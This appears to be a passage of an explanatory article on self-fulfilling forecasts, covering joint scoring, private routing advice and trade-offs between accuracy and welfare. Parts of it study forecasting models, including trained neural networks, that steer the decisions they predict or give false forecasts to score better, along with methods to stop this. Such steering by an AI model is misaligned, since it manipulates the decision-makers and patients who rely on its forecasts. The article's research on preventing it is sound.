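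Hudson's solution, called joint scoring, uses at least two forecasters. Each forecaster's score is their accuracy on the chosen option minus the average accuracy of the others. If two forecasters both know the true risks, steering the hospital towards the more predictable option improves their accuracy equally, so their scores don't change. Lying also becomes risky. If the hospital goes by the more optimistic forecast for each option, an honest rival's forecast of 20% gets patients the extra care, and the liar's forecast of 95% has an expected squared error of 0.72, compared with 0.16 for the rival's.

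Hudson proved that it is then an equilibrium for all forecasters to be honest, and that in every equilibrium the decision-maker takes the option they would choose if they knew the truth. The forecasts for the other options can still be somewhat wrong. If the decision-maker sometimes chose at random, the forecasts for those options would be honest too, and under Hudson's method the random choice need only include options the decision-maker finds acceptable.

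Hudson tested joint scoring on small neural networks in an artificial setting with eight actions and eight outcomes. Without joint scoring, networks trained to exploit their influence became more accurate on the chosen action, but their accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the simulated decision-maker's results stopped improving. With it, both kinds of accuracy and the decision-maker's results kept improving. For networks that had already learned to steer decisions, a version of joint scoring that compared two slightly different forecasts from the same network undid this faster than removing the reward for influence.

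These experiments don't show that ordinary forecasting models steer, because Hudson let each network learn through its effect on the decision, which developers don't normally do. Hudson argues that steering could still arise if a model searches for the forecasts that will score best, or if competition favours models whose forecasts made events easier to predict. Joint scoring would be hard to use in large-scale training. Records of past events contain no decisions that a new model can influence, and real decisions are slow and costly to collect. Developers could use artificial decisions instead, but a model might learn to be honest only about those.

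The theory also assumes that the competing forecasters have the same information. Suppose one has no information and always forecasts 50%, which scores 0.25 whatever happens. The informed forecaster beats it by 0.09 if patients get the extra care and by 0.16 if they don't, so it again benefits from steering the hospital's decision. If the hospital averages the two forecasts, the false 95% is enough to make it withhold the care. Two copies of one model would have the same information, but they would make many of the same mistakes.

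### Splitting a crowd

Thousands of drivers respond to a traffic forecast at once. A navigation company could publish the expected response along with its forecast, telling users that the bridge has room for 1,000 more cars and that 2,800 users would normally take the tunnel. This would be accurate, but it wouldn't tell each driver whether to switch to the bridge. The company could solve that by advising only 1,000 of those 2,800 to switch.

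*Information design in Bayesian routing games* (Cianfanelli, Ambrogio and Como, 2023) points out that public information, even when complete, generally fails to produce the best traffic flow. Suppose a ring road always takes 30 minutes. A short cut takes 60 minutes on days with roadworks, which are half of all days. On clear days it takes 10 minutes plus 40 multiplied by the share of drivers who use it. If everyone knows whether there are roadworks, nobody takes the short cut on days with roadworks, and half the drivers take it on clear days. On clear days the short cut then takes 30 minutes, the same as the ring road, so it saves nobody any time.

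An app that reaches everyone could instead send a random quarter of drivers down the short cut on clear days. They would arrive in 20 minutes and the rest in 30, for an average of 28.75 minutes over all days. But this works only if the rest take the ring road as advised, without knowing whether the app is steering them away from roadworks or limiting traffic on the short cut. When a driver gets this advice, the chance of roadworks is 57%. The short cut would take her 43 minutes on average, so she does best to follow the advice.

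If roadworks occurred on only 10% of days, the short cut would take her 25 minutes on average, so she and many others would ignore the advice until the short cut was crowded again. Researchers use the term "obedience" for the requirement that no user expects to gain by ignoring the advice. Cianfanelli and colleagues found that, on two parallel roads, greater uncertainty makes the best flow easier to achieve, as it does here.

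Ambrogio, Cianfanelli and Como (2025), in *On Optimality of Private Information in Bayesian Routing Games*, also require the advice to be fair, meaning that everyone making the same trip has the same chance of getting each piece of advice. They found conditions under which fair, private advice can achieve the best flow. The simpler versions of these conditions become harder to meet as road networks get more complicated.

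Hu and Ferguson (2026), in *Robust Information Design with Heterogeneous Beliefs in Bayesian Congestion Games*, show that drivers whose beliefs differ from the planner's may not find its advice worth following, and that designing the advice for a wider range of beliefs can lengthen the expected travel time but never shorten it. In the example, the original advice works for anyone who believes that roadworks occur on at least 20% of days. To persuade drivers who believe the figure is 10%, the app would have to send 37% of drivers down the short cut on clear days, and the average trip would rise to about 29 minutes. Sending half would persuade drivers with any belief but would save no time.

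The advice also has to stay private. If a driver on the ring road learns that the app sent her neighbour down the short cut, she knows that there are no roadworks and will want to go that way too. *Information Design in Non-atomic Routing Games with Partial Participation* (2020) studies advice that reaches only part of the population, and in this example one app used by a quarter of all drivers is enough. Several suppliers would need to coordinate. If three apps, each used by a third of drivers, all tried to send a quarter of total traffic down the short cut, three quarters of drivers would take it and the trip would take 40 minutes.

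Varied advice protects accuracy and can save time, but it can't give everyone an advantage over everyone else. Funds could make $10 million in total from the undervalued share, however the supplier divides its advice among them. A supplier that wants its clients to keep a large advantage has to limit how many it serves.

Developers can also vary the models and data behind their forecasts. In Begin and colleagues' markets, copies of a model made less similar errors when they had different roles, but forecasts are harder to keep varied as they improve. It may then be better to vary how people respond to the same forecast. For instance, frost-protection software could base each farm's cutoff on its costs instead of using 50% everywhere, which would smooth the total response.

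### Accuracy or the better result

Even an honest forecaster with perfect information may have to choose between accuracy and the group's welfare. Góis and colleagues give an example with three neighbours in a row, who could be households preparing for a flood. Each end household is safe only if it and the middle household both take precautions. The middle household is safe if any two of the three take precautions. A household takes precautions only if it expects that doing so will determine whether it is safe.

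If a forecaster predicts that all three will act, the middle household relies on its neighbours and does nothing, which leaves the end households unsafe. The only forecast that comes true is that nobody will act. But if the forecaster predicts that only the left and middle households will act, all three act and everyone is safe, even though the forecast is wrong about the right household.

False forecasts also reduce trust in the forecaster. In this three-person case, under the best policy for welfare, the middle household gradually lost its trust in the forecaster, who then had to rebuild it. In Góis and colleagues' simulated networks of 20 people, forecasters trained for accuracy led to very little cooperation unless success required only 20% or 30% of each group to cooperate.

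Góis and colleagues reject deliberately false forecasts as unethical. But when any of several forecasts would come true if published, as with the bank, publishing one influences which future occurs. They describe two views from Khosrowi (2023). On the "mitigation" view, forecasters should account for the causes of their influence and aim for stable, accurate forecasts. On the "appraisal" view, people should judge a forecast partly by its effects, such as the deaths it prevents. Appraisal requires value judgements, such as how to weigh public health against personal freedom. Mitigation may require them too, because in Góis and colleagues' game the search for a stable, accurate forecast usually ends with nobody cooperating.

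Leaving the choice to a scoring rule isn't neutral either, because in the bank example the forecast that causes a run gets the better Brier score. Fybish and Susnjak distinguish needing an accurate prediction from wanting to bring about a particular outcome, and it makes sense to give the two tasks to different people. The forecaster can set out what would happen under each option, or list the forecasts that would come true if issued. Someone accountable for the outcome can then choose. For a bank, that could be the central bank, which can also lend it money to make the better forecast come true. Patients who are able to decide should choose for themselves, with a doctor's advice.

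Routing is harder because an app company answers to its users, not to residents of the side streets. A city government may therefore need to set limits. In an election, only the voters have the right to choose the winner, so if two forecasts with different winners would each come true if published, a pollster should publish both or neither.
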